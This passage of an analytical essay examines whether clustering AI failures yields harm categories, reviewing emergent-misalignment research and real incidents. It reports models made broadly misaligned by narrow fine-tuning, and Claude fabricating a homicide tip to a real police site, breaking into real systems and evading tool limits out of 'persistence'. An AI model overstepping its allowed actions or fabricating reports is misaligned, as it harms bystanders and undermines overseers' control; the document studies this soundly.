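The first two rows are strong evidence, at least for this one model. The third is a reason for caution, because removing the directions after training left most of the misalignment in place. Either other parts of the model can also produce the misalignment, or removing the directions at that stage is a weaker intervention.

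Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components instead of directions. They ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three fine-tuned models by how far the head pushed the activations toward misalignment. Three heads were in the top five every time. Three random lists of five would have about 0.001 heads in common, although models that started from the same original are bound to resemble each other. Giving the top five heads their original outputs cut misaligned answers by much more than doing the same to random heads in the same layers:

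| Training set | No change | Top five heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These rates come from only nine questions, each asked 16 times. The researchers also copied the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. This restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. So the heads are partly interchangeable across training sets, which their shared location alone would not show.

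### Erosion and ordinary generalization

Another explanation, proposed in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that fine-tuning erodes the model's safety training and adds nothing new. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more (r = −0.60), though those models also had more room to get worse. Stronger evidence against the explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the standard version, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole cause.

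Li and colleagues regard the effect as ordinary generalization from training data. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, though they correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the scatter. Models that were simply told to act evil showed no consistent pattern.

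That is good evidence that the model does not switch to an evil character for every question. It is compatible with an evil character that shows more strongly the more a question resembles the training data. This makes membership in a failure category a matter of degree, because the shared cause may account for most of the harm in an answer close to the training data but rather little in a distant one.

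### What a text clustering would do

How a text-based clustering would treat such outputs is a matter of inference from how embeddings work. Suppose an evaluator collects failures from GPT-4o after training on insecure code, together with failures from many ordinary models:

| Output | Likely neighbors |
|---|---|
| Code with a security hole | other programming mistakes |
| Praise for a dictator | answers about history and politics |
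| Violence as a source of quick cash | bad financial advice |
| Advice that would electrocute the user | mistakes about household repairs |

The evaluator would probably see four small problems instead of one, each mixed with failures that have other causes. HDBSCAN might label the rarer outputs as noise.

Clustering descriptions of the errors would help with some of them. A language model would likely describe the last three as malicious, which could put them in the same cluster. But it would probably describe the code as missing a security check, because nothing in the code shows whether the hole came from ignorance or from the same source as the praise for dictators. Failure H, the invented upload page, has the same problem.

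An evaluator could test for a shared cause by fine-tuning copies of a model on insecure code, secure code and the educational version, and recording which copies fail each question. Failures that appear only after training on insecure code would have the same row of passes and fails whatever their subject, as in FailureScope's data. The evaluator could also record how active the toxic persona feature is during each answer. Both methods require the evaluator to already suspect the cause.

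### Misbehaviors that rise and fall together

An easier approach is to check whether models that show one kind of misbehavior also show others. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used 904 scenarios to score 24 leading models on 37 behaviors, such as resisting manipulation by a user and protecting privacy. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviors, 95.3 percent were positive, and the average was 0.54. One component, a weighted sum of the 37 scores, accounted for 60.2 percent of the variation, and the next one for 7.8 percent.

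Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative weight in the main component, at −0.113. A weight so close to zero mostly indicates that self-preservation is unrelated to alignment in general, so an evaluator would learn little about how a model handles its own shutdown from how it handles everything else. Petrova and Burden instead discuss the negative weight as a possible tension between self-preservation and general alignment.

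The other correlations don't establish a common cause inside the models. Developers who work hard on honesty probably work hard on privacy as well, and Petrova and Burden themselves mention this possibility. More capable models also behaved better, with a correlation of 0.72 between capability and the main component in the 19 models that could be compared. If two behaviors each correlated 0.72 with capability and had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at

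$$0.72\times0.72\approx0.52$$

which is close to the observed average. Single behaviors probably follow capability less closely than the main component does, so capability is unlikely to explain all of it. But it could explain a good deal.

Fine-tuning experiments remove some of these differences, because every model gets the same training. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They subtracted each dataset's average first, so the remaining differences are between models. One component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variation. To express how many independent dimensions the changes have, they used the size $\lambda_i$ of each component:

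$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

$D$ is 1 if all eight behaviors rise and fall together and 8 if they vary independently and equally. It was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after the researchers shuffled the behavior labels.

All eight misbehaviors could rise together across models without sharing a cause if some models respond more to any fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B changed a great deal on nearly everything, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their training method reached fewer parts of the Qwen model. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general capability, which may by itself have made some of its answers worse.

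An intervention avoids these problems because it compares a model with itself. Nadaf's model had the same developer, size and training data whether the persona directions were present or not, so none of those can explain why misalignment disappeared. But a large push on the activations may produce bad behavior through a mechanism the model would never use on its own. Wang and colleagues kept their pushes small enough that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent, and testing random directions is a further safeguard. Removing a direction as well as adding it also helps, since removal shows whether the model was relying on it.

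### Is the shared cause too broad to repair?

A direction that covers everything from insults to insecure code might be no more useful to a developer trying to fix a model than a cluster named "errors". The researchers computed many of these directions by contrasting answers that a judge had rated good and bad, so it isn't surprising that the directions change the judge's ratings. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that theirs may also reflect style or content.

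This objection has some force, since a developer who tracked only the overall misalignment rate would miss differences in specific misbehaviors. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley's eight questions. In 68 percent of those pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight misbehaviors, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. Their models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions but still discriminated more. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 213 fine-tuned versions of two models and likewise reports that, in many categories of misbehavior, the versions differ from each other by more than the average change.

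Wang and colleagues' features are more specific than a single trait, though. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Different features also became more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice. A broad cause can therefore have parts, as sycophancy does, and a developer can look for the part that matches the problem.

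A single repair can also fix different failures that share a broad cause. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, its misalignment score fell to 0.5 percent. This passes a version of the repair test, because training in one subject removed misbehavior in others. But even after longer training on health advice, the model wrote insecure code more often than a copy retrained on secure code, so the original fault still needed its own repair.

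Other experiments disagree about how cleanly the narrow fault can be separated from the broader misalignment. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, set a small number of a model's parameters to zero before fine-tuning. The model still learned the narrow fault but became less misaligned elsewhere, and in most cases parameters chosen with one training set also worked for another. Schreiber and Goldstein could separate the two by stopping training early. When misalignment appeared, the models had on average already learned 93 percent of the coding task. By contrast, when Nadaf removed the persona directions, this prevented the narrow fault as well, and the share of bad advice in the trained subject fell from 90 percent to zero. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless adviser at all, which would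 be a serious problem for a developer who also wants it to write convincing villains.

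## What makes a group of failures a category of harm

When one change repairs several failures, the developer has good evidence that they share a cause. But those failures may have caused very different harms, or none, so a shared cause doesn't make them a category of harm.

To harm someone is to set back something they have a stake in, such as their health, money, privacy or reputation. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a definition of this kind in *Harm to Others* (1984). A common way to measure the setback is to compare how well things go for a person $p$ with and without the failure:

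$$h_p=w_p(\text{without the failure})-w_p(\text{with the failure})$$

The failure harms $p$ if $h_p$ is positive. An evaluator can't work out either term from the model's output alone. Failure A, the doubled maximum dose, harms no patient if a nurse notices the mistake, but may kill one if nobody does. Failure G, the upgrade instructions that omit a necessary conversion, wastes an afternoon if the company has a backup of its database. Without one, the data may be permanently lost.

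The comparison is known to miss some dangerous answers. If a doctor would have prescribed the doubled dose anyway, the assistant's answer made the patient no worse off, but it was still dangerous. A separate word for danger therefore helps. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization that advises on economic policy, uses two terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024): AI incidents, in which an AI system leads to harm, and AI hazards, in which it plausibly could.

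### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a real police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

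The model reached a page about a killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. As Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The same words could have had quite different consequences:

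| Where the text goes | Who is worse off |
|---|---|
| A mock website built for testing | nobody |
| The real website, where it ends up as spam (the actual case) | hardly anyone, apart from the officials who later had to look into it |
| The real website, and a detective follows it up | investigators, and perhaps a family given false hope |
| The real website, and it draws suspicion to a passerby | an innocent person |

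Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company found, including this one, had "minimal real-world impact". The police stressed how serious it was for an AI system to pose as someone who knew about a homicide. These statements are compatible, because Anthropic's is about the damage done and the police's is mainly about the danger. The tip was marked as spam, which the model had no control over, and that made the difference between the second row of the table and the rows below it.

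A representation computed only from the tip's text would be identical for a mock tip and a real one, so no clustering algorithm could separate them. Using the whole transcript, which includes the website's address, would have helped here, but a transcript can also be wrong about its setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment. An evaluator who believed those instructions would have classed the four real break-ins as exercises.

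Alarming text is also an unreliable sign of harm. The OECD's online monitor collects news reports about AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Claude AI's Hypothetical Endorsement of Harm Sparks Safety Concerns* (2026), concerns a conversation in which Claude gave a logical justification for killing a human to achieve its goal. The question was hypothetical and nobody was harmed. A language model that rated both texts for harmfulness would surely rate this answer as more harmful than the polite police tip.

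Sometimes a false statement is harmful only because of a fact about the world, such as the existence of the person it names. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 998*, ChatGPT reportedly told a Norwegian man in 2024 that he had killed his two sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The false account led to a defamation complaint under European data protection law.

Anthropic sorted its own cases into four groups by what Claude did: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool. This sorting is sensible for planning safeguards, but the groups aren't harm categories, because actions in the same group can cause different harms. The restricted-data group, for instance, includes a case in which Claude queried a state agency's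 database without paying the fee, so the possible loss was money. A different action in that group could have exposed someone's private records.

Sorting by cause would divide the cases differently again. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content in the police case and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic says its view may change with further analysis.

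### Categories from values and law

Harm depends on what matters to people, so the usual way to make harm categories is to start from values, law and the experience of those affected, and then sort the failures into those categories.

Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, took this approach. They built a benchmark that tests how well a chatbot resists prompts meant to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains the benchmark, divides its twelve hazard categories into three kinds:

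| Kind of hazard | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm |
| Non-physical | nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual | sexual content, specialized advice such as medical or legal advice |

In its description of version 1.1, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions, explains that the list uses the word "hazard" because most of the listed activities are illegal in most places. The word also fits because the benchmark measures what a chatbot writes, and nobody acts on its replies during the test.

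A list like this can include a harm before it has ever happened. No log should contain a successful attack with a weapon of mass destruction that a chatbot helped to build, so no algorithm could find a cluster of such attacks, but a safety test has to cover the possibility. Fixed categories also stay the same when the data change, so people can use them to compare two models or two years. The people who drew up the list can also defend or change a category if someone objects to it. Ghosh and colleagues describe an open process with participants from several fields, but these experts aren't necessarily the people who would be harmed. For example, a family waiting for news about an unsolved murder might have added something to the list.

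A list leaves out whatever its makers didn't think of, which is its main weakness. The police tip might count as a nonviolent crime, because filing a false report is illegal in many places, but the benchmark wouldn't have caught it. According to MLCommons, the current chat version supports only single-turn conversations, in which a user writes once and the model replies once. Nobody asked Claude for a false tip, and the harm came from Claude pressing a button rather than from a reply.

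One remedy is to combine many lists, as MIT's AI Risk Repository does with risks from published frameworks. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the collection grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in its fourth version, in December 2025. The framework counts for each version add up to 74. The repository sorts the risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, and separately by how, when and why they arise.

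Much of the growth must come from different names for the same risks, but some of the risks are new. The first version had 23 subdomains, and a 24th, for risks from several AI agents interacting, was added in 2025, after agents had become common. The update came fairly quickly, but anyone who had sorted failures by the earlier version would have had to put multi-agent failures somewhere else.

Even the domains are not purely kinds of harm. "Privacy and security" refers to people's interests, while "malicious actors and misuse" refers to who causes the harm. Another domain covers failures and limitations of the AI system itself. A criminal's use of a chatbot to steal medical records could fall under more than one domain. The classification by timing also has unclear cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip after its release, but during an internal test, before anyone outside had used it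 for that task.

Some of the newer frameworks in the repository start from real cases. Li and colleagues read 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and classified each by the type of harm, how it came about and who experienced it. Recording these attributes separately is better than putting each incident in a single category, because the classification can then show that two failures harmed the same kind of victim but had different causes. It still covers only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

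### What Clio found

The strongest case for clustering rests on harms that nobody has listed. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find out what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. It works as follows:

1. For each conversation, the system extracts attributes, such as the language, the number of turns and the topic. A language model writes a short answer to questions like "What task is the model being asked to perform?" and leaves out private details.
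2. The system embeds one of these answers for every conversation and groups them with k-means.
3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts, and a model removes any that still reveal private information.
5. It arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad ones down to thousands of narrow ones.
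6. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can color the clusters by size, growth, share of refusals or the scores of a safety classifier.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, far less than paying people to read them.

To check Clio's accuracy, the researchers had a model generate 19,476 artificial conversations from a known set of topics. Clio assigned 94 percent of them to the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. This is a good result for topics, and it held across languages. However, a model wrote the conversations to fit the categories, so they are probably easier to sort than real ones. The 5 percent figure also implies about twenty categories, each with nearly a thousand conversations if they were similar in size. The test therefore gives little information about small groups, and none about whether the clusters correspond to harms.

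Clio's best safety finding was a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write search-engine spam. A single request for a web article about a product looks harmless, and Claude wrote the articles. The abuse was visible only in the pattern of similar requests across many accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts.

In this case, the similarity between conversations was evidence of harm. Coordinated spam is harmful largely because there is a lot of it and it follows a formula. An evaluator who judged each conversation separately, however carefully, would have missed it. The same may be true of other campaigns, such as a flood of nearly identical fake reviews.

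Clio groups conversations, not failures, and most of its clusters cover ordinary uses where nothing has gone wrong, such as web development or running a fantasy game. A human also had to judge that one cluster was a category of abuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe how an analyst might open the "Writing" cluster, notice a large one inside it called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimization), and flag it as a possible violation of Anthropic's terms of service. The analyst would be applying the company's rule against spam, which Clio did not derive from the data.

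The researchers also used Clio to check their safety classifiers by looking for clusters where the classifiers flagged too much or too little. This modest use is convincing because an analyst who finds a cluster of harmless conversations that a classifier often flagged has learned something about the classifier, even if the cluster's boundaries are arbitrary.

Later uses of Clio rely more on fixed lists. The first report of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude at work, came out in February 2025 and used Clio to match conversations to work tasks from a US Department of Labor database. The categories had to come from an outside source so the results could be compared with job statistics. When Anthropic looked for further break-ins in 2026, it described a directed search.

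### Rare and severe failures

That search of about 481 million transcripts found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. If an evaluator clustered transcripts like these using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of ten, the four incidents could not form a cluster of their own unless each had left several transcripts. K-means would probably put them in a large cluster of ordinary security tests, because Claude did much the same thing in those tests as in the real break-ins.

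The trouble begins with the sample. Suppose that some kind of harmful failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, independently, and that a cluster needs ten members. If the sample contains $\lambda$ such failures on average, the chance that it contains at least ten is

$$P(X\ge 10)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

In a sample of a million conversations, the expected number of cases, $\lambda$, is 10, and the chance of seeing at least ten is 54 percent. In a sample of 100,000, $\lambda$ is 1 and the chance is about one in nine million. Even ten cases will form a cluster only if they look alike.

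Clio discards small clusters because a cluster with only a handful of people could reveal who they are. The rule also covers small organizations and villages. But it requires a minimum number of different accounts, so one person who plans something terrible over many conversations will never show up as a cluster. Anthropic has to find that person by other means, such as classifiers that examine each conversation.

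Density methods leave out unusual failures without any such purpose. In PROBELLM's runs, HDBSCAN left out a third to a half of the failures because they were less like their neighbors. Nothing suggests that they were less serious than the failures in clusters.

Ranking clusters by size can also mislead evaluators, because the most frequent failures are not necessarily the most severe. Nine hundred badly formatted tables that each waste a minute waste 15 hours in total, while a single doubled medication dose may kill a patient. A chart of the largest clusters would put the tables at the top and might not show the dose.

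Defenders of clustering can fairly say that it was never meant to find single events, just as doctors don't expect a survey of common complaints to detect a new poison. Doctors have separate systems for reporting unusual deaths. The defense is sound as long as evaluators have a similar system and don't treat the list of clusters as a complete list of what can go wrong.

### Adding harm to the representation

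An evaluator can add severity to a representation that leaves it out. *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models* (Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues at IBM, 2023) introduced AttaQ, a set of 1,402 questions designed to provoke harmful answers. It also presented methods for clustering the questions by both their similarity in meaning and the harmfulness of a model's answers. Each resulting group covers a subject area where the model tends to give harmful answers, and the groups are named automatically.

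This improves on clustering failures alone, because the safe answers have harmfulness scores too, so a region stands out only if the model does worse there. But the score measures how bad the answer looks. The hypothetical justification for killing would score higher than the police tip, just as it would with a text classifier.

Adding severity also creates a new choice. A simple method is to treat it as one more coordinate. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the texts of two failures and $s_i$ and $s_j$ are their severity scores, the new distance is

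$$d'_{ij}=\sqrt{d_{ij}^2+w^2(s_i-s_j)^2}$$

The weight $w$ controls how much severity counts. Take failure A (the doubled dose), B (agreeing that antibiotics cure colds) and H (the upload page without a security check). Say that the text distance is 1 between A and B and 3 between A and H, and that A and H both have a severity of 9 while B has 3:

| Weight on severity | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to H | A's nearer neighbor |
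|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| 0.3 | 2.06 | 3.00 | B |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 3.00 | H |
| 1 | 6.08 | 3.00 | H |

At low weights, A sits with a much milder failure about medicine. At high weights, it sits with H, so a possible poisoning and a possible break-in end up together because both are grave. Neither group is a harm category, since severity is only one part of harm. (IBM's methods need not work exactly like this, but any method that combines meaning and harmfulness has to decide how much each one counts.)

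The evaluator could also record who stands to lose, what they would lose, whether the setting was real, whether anyone relied on the output, and whether the damage can be undone. With these fields, A would differ from H in the right way. But "bodily injury" and "loss of data" are already harm categories that somebody had to choose. Once the records contain them, the evaluator can sort by them, and clustering is useful mainly for finding unexpected combinations.

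Some of this information is also missing when the evaluator runs the analysis. Anthropic discovered the police tip on September 28, more than two months after the model had sent it, and the police then had to look up what had happened to it. A harm record therefore needs updating as people report back. Someone has to assign the severity scores, and developers have an interest in low ones. Bot Mutiny reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the openness but called for independent verification.

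### Reviewing the noise and matching clusters to a list

An easier remedy is to read the failures that the algorithm leaves out. Reading them at random is inefficient because severe failures may be rare. If the algorithm leaves out 5,000 failures and five of them are severe, someone who reads 300 at random has only about a 27 percent chance of seeing even one of the five. It is better to have a model rate every failure for possible damage and to read the worst ones first. This should include failures inside large clusters, where an innocuous title can obscure a severe case. A small random sample is still worth reading because the ratings will miss things like the police tip.

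Evaluators can also match their clusters to a fixed list such as AILuminate's, which combines discovery with categories that people have agreed on. Matching by cluster name alone can easily mislead. Suppose a log contains 500 privacy violations, and a cluster called "privacy leaks" has 100 members, of which 90 are real violations. The name describes most of the cluster accurately, but the cluster contains only 18 percent of the privacy violations in the log. If the cluster doubles in size next month, privacy violations may have become more common, or the algorithm may have put a larger share of them in that cluster.

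To avoid this, reviewers can assign the individual failures to categories and leave the clusters out of the count. They need to be able to choose several categories, because a leak of medical records can harm both a patient and a hospital, and they need a "none of these" option. The most interesting clusters are those in which many failures get "none of these", because they may show a harm that the list left out. Somebody can then ask the people affected whether it should be added. Clusters in which every failure fits an existing category are less interesting, but they show where to look for more examples.

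### Clustering incident reports

Reports of real incidents contain much of what model logs lack, including who suffered and how badly. The OECD's monitor lists about 19,660 incidents and hazards, and it groups news articles that cover the same event. This clustering has a definite right answer, because two articles either describe the same event or they don't. In a typical case, ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Fortune's report and Bot Mutiny's all describe the same police tip in different words, and published accounts differ by a day on when Anthropic told the police. A good method has to group these articles despite such differences.

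The monitor uses similarity to group articles into events, and a separate judgment about damage to assign the kind of harm. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an OECD entry about Claude's break-ins, lists the harm types as "Economic/Property" and "Reputational" and the affected stakeholders as businesses. An AI system wrote the explanation, which classifies the event as an incident because the harm actually happened. The OECD cautions that information in the monitor doesn't represent its official views. Still, it is a good idea to keep the two steps separate.

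The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, offers a map that places incidents with similar text near each other. It also publishes roundups by theme, including one for early 2026 that puts nine incidents under chatbots, AI companions and risks of self-harm. The theme's description ranges from self-harm and reinforced delusions to customer support failures. These all involve a chatbot, which makes the theme convenient for readers, but a person in a suicidal crisis and a customer who can't get a refund have not suffered the same kind of harm. Another theme, policing and public institutions, groups incidents by where the harm occurred.

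An algorithm that clustered the texts of these reports would likely produce similar themes, because journalists write about the product, the company and the setting. The clusters would also reflect what the news media choose to cover. A false homicide tip makes headlines, whereas thousands of slightly wrong answers about medicines probably don't, even if together they do more damage. Incident reports also rarely include the model's full transcript, which an evaluator would need to investigate the cause. Linking each report to its transcript would show evaluators both the damage and evidence of how it happened, but usually only the developer can do that.
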